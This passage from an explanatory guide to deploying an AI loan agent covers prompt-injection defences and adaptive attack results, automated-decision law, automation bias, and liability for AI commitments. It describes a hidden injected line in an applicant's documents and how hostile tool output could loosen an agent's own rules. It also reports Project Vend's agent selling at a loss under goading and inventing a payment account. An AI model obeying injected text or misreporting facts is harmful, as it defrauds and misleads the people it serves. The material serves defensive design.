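The losses in banking are large partly because many of those tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the rules are meant to block. Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, raised the travel score from 41% to 68%, so current models would probably lose fewer tasks than the table shows.

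The perfect security score warrants more caution. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. This meant no attack could arrive through a field wrongly marked as trusted, but a real organisation has to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from. They also left the limited yes-or-no answers out of the FIDES version they tested, because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need them.

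### CaMeL and Progent

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) separates planning from reading more strictly. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, explains that a planning model writes a short program from the user's request alone, before the agent reads anything untrusted. A quarantined model handles the documents. CaMeL records where each value came from and who may read it, and a policy uses these records to allow or deny each tool call.

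For the loan agent, the program might extract Hale's monthly income from the statement, compare it with the lender's criteria and save a recommendation. The hidden line could change the income figure, but it couldn't add an email step because the program is already written. If the program included an email step, CaMeL could refuse to send the email to an address taken from the statement.

*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) reports that CaMeL achieves provable security on 77% of AgentDojo tasks. "Provable" means that the guarantee comes from the structure of the program and its policies and doesn't depend on a model noticing an attack. Flawed policies would still weaken the guarantee.

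Progent restricts tool calls without tracking where data came from. Its rules allow or forbid each tool under stated conditions, much as the lender's policy enforcement point compares the customer number in a request with the one on the application. A person can write the rules, or a model can write them for each task. According to the prompts in *Progent* (2025), a model can also revise the rules when the result of a tool call changes what the task needs.

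Those revisions are a weak point. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's result may lead the system to loosen its own rules. It also notes that Progent doesn't protect the agent's text output, which for the lender includes the most important output, the recommendation.

### Tests against attackers who adapt

The original AgentDojo attacks use fixed wording, so a defence can score well by recognising that wording. A real attacker would try again with different text. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with a model that rewrites the planted text up to six times. The only feedback the model gets is whether each attempt worked, which a real attacker could also find out, for example by checking whether stolen money arrived.

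One study tested ten defences, including CaMeL and Progent, on five models. Filters did much worse than their earlier scores suggested. On GPT-4o-mini, a filter called PIGuard blocked every fixed attack but let 28.0% of adaptive attacks succeed. Progent let 7.7% succeed, compared with 52.4% for an agent with no defence.

Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Progent reduced it by at most seven percentage points. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL's loss as "comparatively modest" and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Ma and colleagues' main tests used smaller, cheaper models, which may explain part of the disagreement, because CaMeL fails a task if its planner writes a faulty program. An organisation should measure the loss on its own tasks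 and model before relying on either account.

Results also depend on how well a defence fits the agent. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL's approach and Progent to an agent that types free-form commands into a computer, and tested each on 200 combinations of attack and task with each of five models. Neither measurably improved security. *INFUSE* limits that conclusion to its own adaptations, but the result is a reason not to assume that a defence will work as well in a different system. Free-form commands are probably harder to control than a short list of tools with fixed inputs, which is all the loan agent needs.

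The wording of the user's request can also affect how often attacks succeed. Ma and colleagues compared requests that specify everything, such as changing an address to one given in the request, with requests that leave the action to outside content, such as completing an online to-do list. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time on fully specified tasks and 54.2% of the time on open-ended ones. When the user has asked the agent to find instructions in a document, a malicious instruction can look like ordinary content.

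The lender should therefore have Ruiz start each assessment with a button that runs a fixed request, instead of typing "deal with whatever is in this file". Because the steps barely change between applications, ordinary software can run them in order and call the model only to read documents and draft the recommendation. This provides much of CaMeL's protection without a model writing a new program each time. It would suit a general office assistant less well, because such an agent often has to read something before it can tell what to do next.

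### Wrong labels

Information-flow control enforces labels even when they are wrong. A lender could mislabel an entire credit report as trusted because it comes from a credit bureau. The applicant may have written part of it, since US consumers can add a short statement to their credit files to dispute an entry. The lender should label the statement as untrusted and the numerical score as trusted, using the same approach as FIDES, which labels parts of a tool's result separately.

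Labels on old documents are likely to be worse. Suppose the lender checks 200 statements and finds that six have labels that let too many people read them. At that 3% rate, about 360 of the roughly 12,000 applications it receives each year would include a statement with the same fault. The lender can limit the damage by treating unlabelled documents as untrusted and highly restricted until someone classifies them. That creates work, but the opposite default would expose a file whenever somebody forgot to label it.

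### What people can infer from permitted facts

An agent can reveal a restricted fact without sending any restricted text. Suppose a branch manager may see average incomes but not any individual applicant's income. She asks the agent for the average across ten applicants, which is $50,000, and then for the average across nine of them, which is $48,000. She can now work out the tenth person's income:

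10 × $50,000 − 9 × $48,000 = $68,000

Each answer is permitted on its own, so the agent has to consider them together. The lender could refuse to give averages for groups that differ by only one or two people, though a patient user may find another combination that reveals the restricted data. CNIL and CIANum raise the related concern that agents that combine many sources can deduce more and more about someone's private life.

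An agent's choice of action can also leak information. Suppose the loan agent sends an applicant's name to an outside fraud-checking company only when the credit report shows a recent bankruptcy. The company may be allowed to receive names, but it can infer the bankruptcy from the request. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES doesn't prevent this kind of leak. Preventing it completely would essentially mean banning any action that outsiders can observe once the agent has read secret data, which they consider too restrictive. In this case, the lender can avoid the leak more simply by sending the company every applicant's name or none.

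### Blocking too much

Labels become more restrictive as an agent reads more. If the loan agent assesses Hale's application and then another customer's in the same session, neither customer may read the combined text, so the agent can't write to either of them. The lender's practice of starting a new session for each application also prevents this.

Some useful outputs will still fail the rules. If Ruiz wants to send Hale a letter that the agent drafted after reading Hale's credit report, someone has to be able to release it. The data owner should decide in advance who can release which kinds of information. Ruiz might be allowed to release a letter that lists missing documents, after checking that it contains nothing from the report, but not one that quotes Hale's credit history.

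If officers can't send ordinary letters, they will copy the text into their own email, where it no longer carries a label. The lender should count blocked outputs by rule and read a sample each month. When a rule mostly blocks harmless letters, a more precise label or a tool that returns less data is usually a better fix than exempting the agent from the rule, which would also let through the email that Hale's hidden line requested.

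## Using the agent's analysis in regulated decisions

Helen Brandt's approval record lets the loan agent recommend approval or refusal and leaves the decision to an officer. If officers nearly always follow the agent, a court may treat its recommendation as the decision. Applicants would then have rights that the lender must be ready to honour.

### When a recommendation becomes the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. According to the law firm TLT, it applies when there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. The GDPR gives the example of an online credit application that is refused automatically. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the article is a prohibition in principle, so it protects even applicants who have never heard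 of it. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) gave "decision" a wide meaning in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores for how likely people are to repay and sells them to banks, which decide whether to lend. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that companies could otherwise get around Article 22 by dividing the work. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes their observation that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

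The example lender runs its own agent, but the same reasoning probably applies to its customers in the EU. Suppose the agent recommends refusing 300 applications a month and officers overturn three. Officers then follow 99% of these recommendations, so the lender would need other evidence that they consider each file. The lender should also check whether its own criteria exclude everyone below a fixed credit score. If they do, the score may be the decision for those applicants, however carefully an officer reads the rest of the file.

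### How much human involvement is enough

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR and defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes a shift from a general ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. A UK lender may now automate most loan decisions if it informs applicants and lets them comment, ask for a person to intervene, and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use specially protected data, such as health information, which a bank statement can easily reveal.

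The Act doesn't specify how much involvement is meaningful. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on 31 March 2026, according to Stevens & Bolton. In a draft impact assessment that May, the ICO (2026) cited evidence that organisations were applying the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently. Chambers, a legal directory, published advice to employers that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have authority to change it. An officer who reads refusals a week after the letters are sent would not meet that standard.

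California has the most precise definition of human involvement. Its privacy regulator's rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. As Faegre Drinker quote them, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. The rules come into force on 1 January 2027, according to Littler. Businesses that use such technology for hiring decisions without that involvement must assess the risks, give notice before use, and honour certain opt-out and access rights.

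National Law Review reports that the rules can also cover credit scoring without real human review. But the rules rest on the California Consumer Privacy Act, which exempts personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, including much of what a consumer lender collects. The lender may therefore owe these duties to its job applicants but not to most of its borrowers. It can still use the definition as a design standard, because review by someone who meets all three parts would probably count as meaningful involvement in the UK too.

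### Explaining a refusal

In the United States, a lender must explain a loan refusal to the applicant, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally requires the lender to send an adverse-action notice within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The notice must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. "You did not reach our qualifying score" is not specific enough. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the agency that supplied it, disclose any score it used, and explain the applicant's rights to get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it.

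In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled that the company responsible for an automated decision must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which wouldn't explain it adequately. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, handing over the algorithm isn't enough, but it may be appropriate to tell the person how different data would have changed the result. Mondaq adds that the explanation should let the person contest the decision, and that courts have to balance the right to an explanation against trade secrets.

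The "actually applied" standard is hard for an agent built on a language model to meet. The model can write a fluent explanation of any recommendation, but that explanation may not match what produced it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing this. The lender can avoid most of the problem by using the agent only to extract figures from documents and ordinary software to apply the lending criteria to them. The officer can then check both the figures and the calculation, and the letter can state the reason that decided the case.

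### The EU AI Act's oversight duties

The EU AI Act treats assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking), disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A lender that builds its own agent would probably have both sets of duties.

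These duties don't apply yet. A law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reports. However, Article 22 of the GDPR already limits what the lender can do.

Regulators may also find the duties hard to enforce. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that proving a reviewer was biased requires knowing what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. There may be no agreed answer to a question of fairness, such as which of two candidates deserved an interview. The paper concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now. The lender would be in a better position if it could show how its officers perform on files with known correct answers.

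| Rule | What brings a loan decision under it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | An automated result that determines the decision or on which the lender draws strongly | In force |
| UK GDPR Articles 22A–22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| California's automated decision rules | A significant decision without the defined human involvement, unless an exemption applies | In force from 1 January 2027 |
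| US adverse-action rules | A refusal of credit, whoever or whatever decides | In force |
| EU AI Act oversight duties | Using AI to assess a person's creditworthiness | Apply from 2 December 2027 |

### A review procedure

The following procedure would help the lender meet all of these rules:

1. The lender assigns each file to an officer with the competence, time and authority to disagree with the agent.
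2. For high-stakes files, the officer records a first view before seeing the recommendation.
3. The officer checks the facts behind the recommendation in the original documents.
4. The officer decides and records the reasons.
5. The lender tells the applicant the reasons and how to contest them.
6. If the applicant contests the decision, a different officer reconsiders it with any new information.

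Officers should know the agent's usual mistakes, such as overlooking income from second jobs, and when to overrule it. The lender could list the grounds for overruling: a wrong fact, a missing fact, a misapplied criterion, or an exceptional circumstance. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) gives a recent job change and temporary hardship as examples of exceptional circumstances. The list shouldn't include a general impression of the applicant, because that is where an officer's prejudice is most likely to affect the decision.

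Time is the easiest of the three to cut. In Los Angeles, court attorneys check debt collectors' requests for default judgments, which courts grant when the defendant doesn't respond. Worledge and colleagues estimate that the attorneys spend an average of four minutes verifying more than a dozen requirements in each case. The researchers' own trained reviewers needed 14.1 minutes. The researchers also audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment, and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount. The attorneys had no AI to defer to, so these errors show that a heavy caseload alone can lead reviewers to miss problems.

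An officer who sees the agent's recommendation to refuse before she reads the file may look for reasons to refuse. Hiding the recommendation until she has recorded a provisional answer should prevent this, but the evidence is mixed. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) reports a trial in which 70 US doctors were randomly assigned to see an AI's diagnosis either before or after giving their own. Doctors who saw it first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%, up from 75% before they saw it. The three-point difference could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On final diagnoses and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher.

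The AI alone averaged 87% in that trial, so doctors who deferred to it usually did better. Recording the reviewer's view before they see the agent's is more useful where the agent is weaker than the reviewer, or where its errors affect particular groups of people. It also lets the lender keep measuring how often officers would have disagreed with the agent. There is also a reason to hide the officer's view from the agent, since the AI in the trial may have been repeating what the doctor had typed. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor answered first, but only 3% when the AI did.

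The lender should use facts known before the agent runs to choose which files officers assess before seeing its recommendation. It could choose every loan above $15,000 and a random tenth of the rest. If the software hid only recommendations to refuse, officers would soon learn that a hidden recommendation meant refusal.

**Checking facts.** The agent should link each figure to the line of the document it came from. Worledge and colleagues tested this design with 66 law students, who reviewed default judgment requests with and without an AI assistant that cited quotes and tables in the court files. With the assistant, they were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest on requirements that involved a lot of searching. The students had more time than court staff, so the results may differ in a busy office. The officer also can't use the links to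 find what the agent left out, so they still have to read the statements.

The software should require the officer to give a reason whether she agrees or disagrees with the agent. If she has to type a reason only when she disagrees, agreeing becomes the quickest way to clear the queue.

### One refused loan

In April 2027, Nadia Karim applies for a three-year, $12,000 loan that would cost her about $400 a month. The lender's criteria limit an applicant's total debt payments to 40% of income. The software happens to select her file for a first view, so Dana Ruiz reads it without seeing the recommendation.

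Ruiz finds that Karim earns $3,200 a month and pays $980 a month on existing debts. With the new loan, she would owe $1,380 a month, or 43% of her income. Ruiz records a provisional refusal.

The software then shows her that the agent also recommended refusal, but calculated 48% because it counted existing payments of $1,130. Ruiz follows the link to the credit report and sees that the extra $150 was for a car loan that Karim paid off in February. She confirms the refusal, records 43% as the reason, and reports the agent's error to the model risk team.

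The error didn't change the result, but if Ruiz had accepted the recommendation, the lender's letter would have given Karim a false reason, and she might have spent weeks disputing a correct credit report. The letter instead states the income and debts that Ruiz verified, the 40% limit and the result. It adds that Karim would have met the limit with a monthly income of $3,450, or with a loan of about $9,000. It also includes the required details about the credit report and explains how to ask for another review.

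Karim replies with eight months of payslips from a weekend job that pays $450 a month into an account at another bank. A second officer, Lee, recalculates:

$1,380 ÷ ($3,200 + $450) = 37.8%

Lee approves the loan. Neither Ruiz nor the agent could have found the second job, because nothing in the file mentioned it. Karim knew which information to send because the letter gave a specific reason.

### Whether reviewers correct an AI's errors

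Brandt accepted about ten wrong decisions a month, assuming that officers catch four out of five of the agent's errors. Experiments with other professionals suggest that assumption is optimistic.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. If the lender's officers corrected only 45.5% of the agent's 50 monthly errors, about 27 wrong decisions would remain, more than the 18 that void Brandt's approval.

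Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI each diagnosed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole difference came from the three cases with faulty recommendations, it was about 28 points on each. No group worked without AI, so the trial doesn't show whether doctors given faulty recommendations did worse than they would have with none.

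Warnings about specific cases may help more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial of 72 trained doctors, again put errors into half of the recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. One group also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The lender could have a second model extract the same income and debts, then flag files where the two disagree. This check would miss errors that both models make, for example on a badly scanned statement.

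Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran the largest study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. One group had no AI. A second saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw recommendations from a generic model that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate.

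The warning didn't protect applicants, because participants were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. They had tended to favour women without AI, but discriminated against women and Italians with the generic model. The fair model removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias, because participants still acted on their own preferences.

Even when the AI rated one applicant much higher, these reviewers chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion (a reluctance to take advice from software) rather than automation bias. The stakes were a few euros in an online game, so real lending may differ. But these professionals often overrode the AI, and its discrimination still affected their choices. Counting overrides, a common measure of oversight,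 would not have revealed this, so the lender should also compare outcomes across groups of applicants.

### The case against a human reviewer

A lender might reasonably ask whether the officer improves decisions. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in car lending in which algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than the human process. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes an experiment in which people given algorithmic advice became more accurate but still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone.

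Other critics think the reviewer will add nothing. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) called many common assumptions about human oversight overly optimistic in a 2025 report. The problem may also grow as agents improve. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a reviewer who has less reason to pay attention as the AI gets better, so a better AI can lead to worse results from the two together.

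The evidence from lending on removing people from decisions is mixed. In Jansen and colleagues' experiment, human and algorithmic underwriters performed similarly on low-risk, less complex loans. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a small-business lender whose officers decide after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more profit beyond the AI's advice when they collected and used soft information, such as impressions from conversations, and less when their incentives conflicted with the lender's. *1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang) reported a field experiment at an Asian microloan company, where evaluators made better decisions and showed less gender bias when they had both extensive information and explanations from the machine.

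The lender's instructions to its officers also seem to matter. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports another field experiment on loan evaluation. According to Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the researchers encouraged them to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically.

The lender could therefore move officers' time from simple approvals to proposed refusals, where they add most. Spending five minutes instead of 15 on each of 400 simple approvals a month would free about 67 hours, enough for another 13 minutes on each of 300 proposed refusals. Brandt would have to sign a new record first, because the current one requires 15 minutes for every file. EU law may also treat the quick approvals as automated decisions.

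A human reviewer matters for reasons besides accuracy. An officer has authority to commit the lender, can be questioned about her reasons, and can reconsider when an applicant sends new evidence. Karim's case needed all of this, even though Ruiz and the agent had reached the same answer. The officer doesn't need to judge credit better than the software to fill this role, but she must have considered the file. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) calls a human reviewer weak evidence of control unless the reviewer has the time, authority and information to correct the system.

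The experiments above mostly measure accuracy and bias, so they don't show how much appeals help applicants. To find out, the lender would have to count how many applicants contest a refusal and how many of those refusals it reverses. Very few may contest one, since defendants respond in only 6% of the debt collection cases filed in Los Angeles courts. If the same share of the lender's 300 refused applicants appealed, only 18 would get another review. A second officer should therefore also re-examine a random sample of the other 282 each month, and ask those applicants for any missing information they hadn't thought to send.

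## Letting the agent make commitments to outsiders

Helen Brandt's approval record forbids the loan agent from contacting anyone outside the lender. Suppose she now wants the agent to send the offer letter once an officer has approved a loan, because applicants wait two days for a letter that takes a minute to write. Sending offers would put the agent in Tier 4, so her manager has to decide whether to make an exception. He needs to know which of the agent's messages could bind the lender, and how much the agent could commit the lender to before anyone noticed a fault.

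### What counts as a commitment

An offer becomes a contract when the other side accepts it, so the lender risks being bound as soon as the applicant can accept. Other acts also bind the lender, but less obviously.

| Act | Example at the lender | Why it is hard to take back |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | Emailing an applicant a $10,000 loan at 9.7% | The applicant can accept before anyone sees a mistake |
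| Acceptance | Replying "that's fine" when a borrower proposes paying $300 a month instead of $400 | The reply may change the loan agreement |
| Payment | Paying out a loan | The recipient may already have spent the money |
| Regulatory filing | Submitting a quarterly lending report | A false figure may break the law even if the lender corrects it later |
| Disclosure | Sending a credit report to a broker | The broker has read it |
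| Statement a customer may rely on | Telling an applicant that early repayment is free | The applicant may borrow because of it |

An assessor will notice a tool called "send offer" or "make payment", but may miss commitments like the acceptance and the statement about early repayment, which an agent can make with only a chat window.

### When information creates liability

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied for the reduction, but the airline refused.

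In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation. Even without a contract about the refund, a customer can win such a claim by showing that the company owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money.

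Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. Another page on the site had the correct information, but that didn't help Air Canada because customers had no reason to trust one part of the site over another.

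The decision doesn't bind other courts, and a company with stronger evidence might do better. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy. The sum was small because only one person claimed; if 1,000 travellers had relied on the same answer and lost the same amount, the airline would have owed about C$650,000.

The lender could face a similar claim. Suppose the agent had told Nadia Karim, while she waited for her second review, that her loan would go through once she sent payslips. If she had turned down another lender because of that message and then been refused the loan, she could argue that she relied on it, even though the lender had made no offer. The lender should limit the agent's answers about fees and eligibility to approved text and route other questions to an officer.

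### Whose act it is

In law, an agent is a person or company with authority to act for someone else. Software isn't one, because it has no legal personality and nobody can sue it. The law instead attributes what the software does to whoever uses it.

In the United States, the main statute is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law that states enact individually. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. It applies only where both parties have agreed to deal electronically. The Act calls a program that acts without a person's review an "electronic agent" but still treats it as a tool.

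The West Virginia Legislature's version, *§39A-1-14. Automated transaction*, allows two such programs to form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. A program and a person can also form one. The lender therefore couldn't get out of an offer just by proving that no employee had seen it.

In July 2024, the United Nations commission on international trade law adopted a newer template, the Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025). It has legal force only in countries that enact it. Under Article 7, the parties can agree how to attribute a system's actions. If they don't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The accompanying guide lists factors that may identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

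If the lender rents its agent from a supplier, the agent's offers would usually still count as the lender's. Any claim the lender has against the supplier falls under other law. The agent's actions can be attributed to the lender even when the result is unexpected. Under Article 10, using an automated system is also no excuse for breaking a legal rule, so a false lending report filed by the agent counts as the lender's.

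### Mistakes and actions beyond the instructions

UNCITRAL separates attribution from liability. An agent's offer can be attributed to the lender even if another rule releases the lender from it. The law is least settled on this point.

Suppose the agent swaps two digits and offers a three-year, $10,000 loan at 7.9% instead of 9.7%. The lender loses about $300 in interest, and the applicant has no reason to suspect an error. If the agent also misplaces the decimal point and offers 0.79%, the lender loses about $1,440, and the applicant probably should have noticed.

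Article 8 of the Model Law prevents the other party from relying on an automated action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it. The lender might therefore escape the 0.79% offer but not the 7.9% one. The article also covers interference by third parties. If Tom Hale's hidden line had caused the agent to send him an offer, he could hardly claim he thought the lender expected it. But Article 8 is optional, so a country can enact the Model Law without it.

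The American statute gives individuals who deal with a program a right to undo some errors. A loan applicant who types $50,000 instead of $5,000 may be able to cancel if the program gave her no chance to correct the figure and she acts promptly. The lender can't use that right when its agent makes an error, so it has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

That law often depends on what the other party knew, so it is hard to apply when that party is also using software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a trading platform led a program to sell one cryptocurrency for another at about 250 times the market rate. The platform reversed the trades. A majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal examined what the programmer knew and intended when he wrote the program, and held that the trades were binding.

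His program was deterministic, so the same input always gave the same output. Nobody writes a pricing rule into a language model that way, so a court would have less to examine. UNCITRAL's working group considered a rule on whose state of mind counts, but the final text leaves the question to judges.

Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* quotes the legal scholar LH Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm don't show enough intention to support a contractual promise. If a court agreed, a lender that gave its agent vague instructions might be able to escape the resulting contracts, but it might also be unable to enforce them. Businesses can settle some of these questions between themselves in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms for this,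 although the European Law Institute had not yet approved the May draft.

When a human employee exceeds her instructions, her employer may still be bound if it led the outsider to believe she had authority, so a secret limit gives it little protection. Courts may well reason similarly about an agent. If the lender privately limits the agent to offers of up to $10,000 and the agent emails an offer of $20,000 on the lender's letterhead, the applicant has no way to know about the limit. The lender should have software block the larger offer, because a policy document may not protect it once the offer is sent.

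### Project Vend

An agent can also agree to bad terms when nothing has malfunctioned. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money* reports that the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack.

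The agent handed out discounts, and Anthropic says that employees goaded it into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account that it had made up.

The shop did better in a second phase. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, the developers gave the agent a customer database, stock lists with purchase prices and a web browser. They also made it research and calculate a price before quoting one. A separate agent sold T-shirts and stress balls at margins above 40%. The company attributed the improvement more to these procedures and tools than to the AI "CEO" it had added to supervise the shop.

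Its agents were still naive about contracts. They were ready to agree to buy onions at a price fixed months ahead, until somebody pointed out that US law bans onion futures.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Anthropic upgraded the model at the same time as the procedures, so the trial can't separate their effects. The tungsten cubes became profitable only after Andon Labs bought a laser engraving machine, which changed the product. The customers were mostly employees having fun, and today's models are far more capable than Claude Sonnet 3.7. But loan applicants have more to gain from a discount than Anthropic's staff did, and the remedy is easy to implement. Ordinary software can look up the interest rate in the lender's table, so the agent has no rate to negotiate.

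### A delegation-of-authority schedule for the agent

Many organisations keep a delegation-of-authority schedule, a table showing which employees may commit the organisation to what. A branch manager might be able to sign a supply contract worth up to $20,000, for example, and need a director's signature above that. The lender can add the agent to its schedule:

| Act | To whom | Limit on each | Terms | Daily total | Who approves the rest |
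|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request a missing document | The applicant, at the address on the application | One request per application | Fixed letter | 60 letters | Loan officer |
| Send a loan offer | An applicant whose loan an officer has approved | $10,000 | Standard agreement; rate from the lender's table; open for 14 days | $150,000 | Loan officer up to $25,000; Brandt above that |
| Pay out a loan | Nobody; the agent only prepares the payment | None | None | None | Payments clerk |
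| Change the terms of a loan | Nobody | None | None | None | Loan officer |
| File a report or make a public statement | Nobody; the agent only drafts it | None | None | None | Compliance officer |

Employees can use judgment where a schedule has gaps, but software needs each entry to refer to something it can look up. "Reasonable customers" is therefore useless as a counterparty, while "an applicant whose loan an officer has approved" works because the lending system stores the approval and the agent can't edit it. The system should reject any commitment the schedule doesn't list.

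The schedule also separates sending an offer from deciding to lend. An officer has already approved each loan, so a sending error can result in an applicant getting the wrong letter but shouldn't result in a loan to someone the lender would have refused.

### Limits on the total

A limit on each offer doesn't limit the total. If the agent may offer up to $10,000 at a time and sends 40 offers in a day, it can commit the lender to:

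40 × $10,000 = $400,000

Suppose that on a normal day it would send about 17 offers averaging $6,000, or roughly $100,000. A cap of $150,000 leaves room for a busy day and cuts the worst case by more than half. The policy enforcement point then allows an offer only if both of these are true:

offer ≤ $10,000

offer + total already offered today ≤ $150,000

A daily cap still allows offers to accumulate. Each offer stays open for 14 days, which includes ten working days, so the agent could have $1.5 million in open offers without exceeding the daily cap. The lender should cap the total value of open offers separately. It should also add up each applicant's offers, or the agent could split a $30,000 loan into three offers of $10,000. If several agents send offers, they should share one cap.

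If $6,000 remains and the agent submits two $6,000 offers at the same moment, both can pass the check before either one reduces the balance. The policy enforcement point should therefore reserve the money before it releases each offer and return it to the balance if sending fails.

### Separating preparation from release

Suppose Dana Ruiz approves a $9,500 loan. The lender can handle the offer as follows:

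1. The lending system stores her approval, the amount and the applicant's address.
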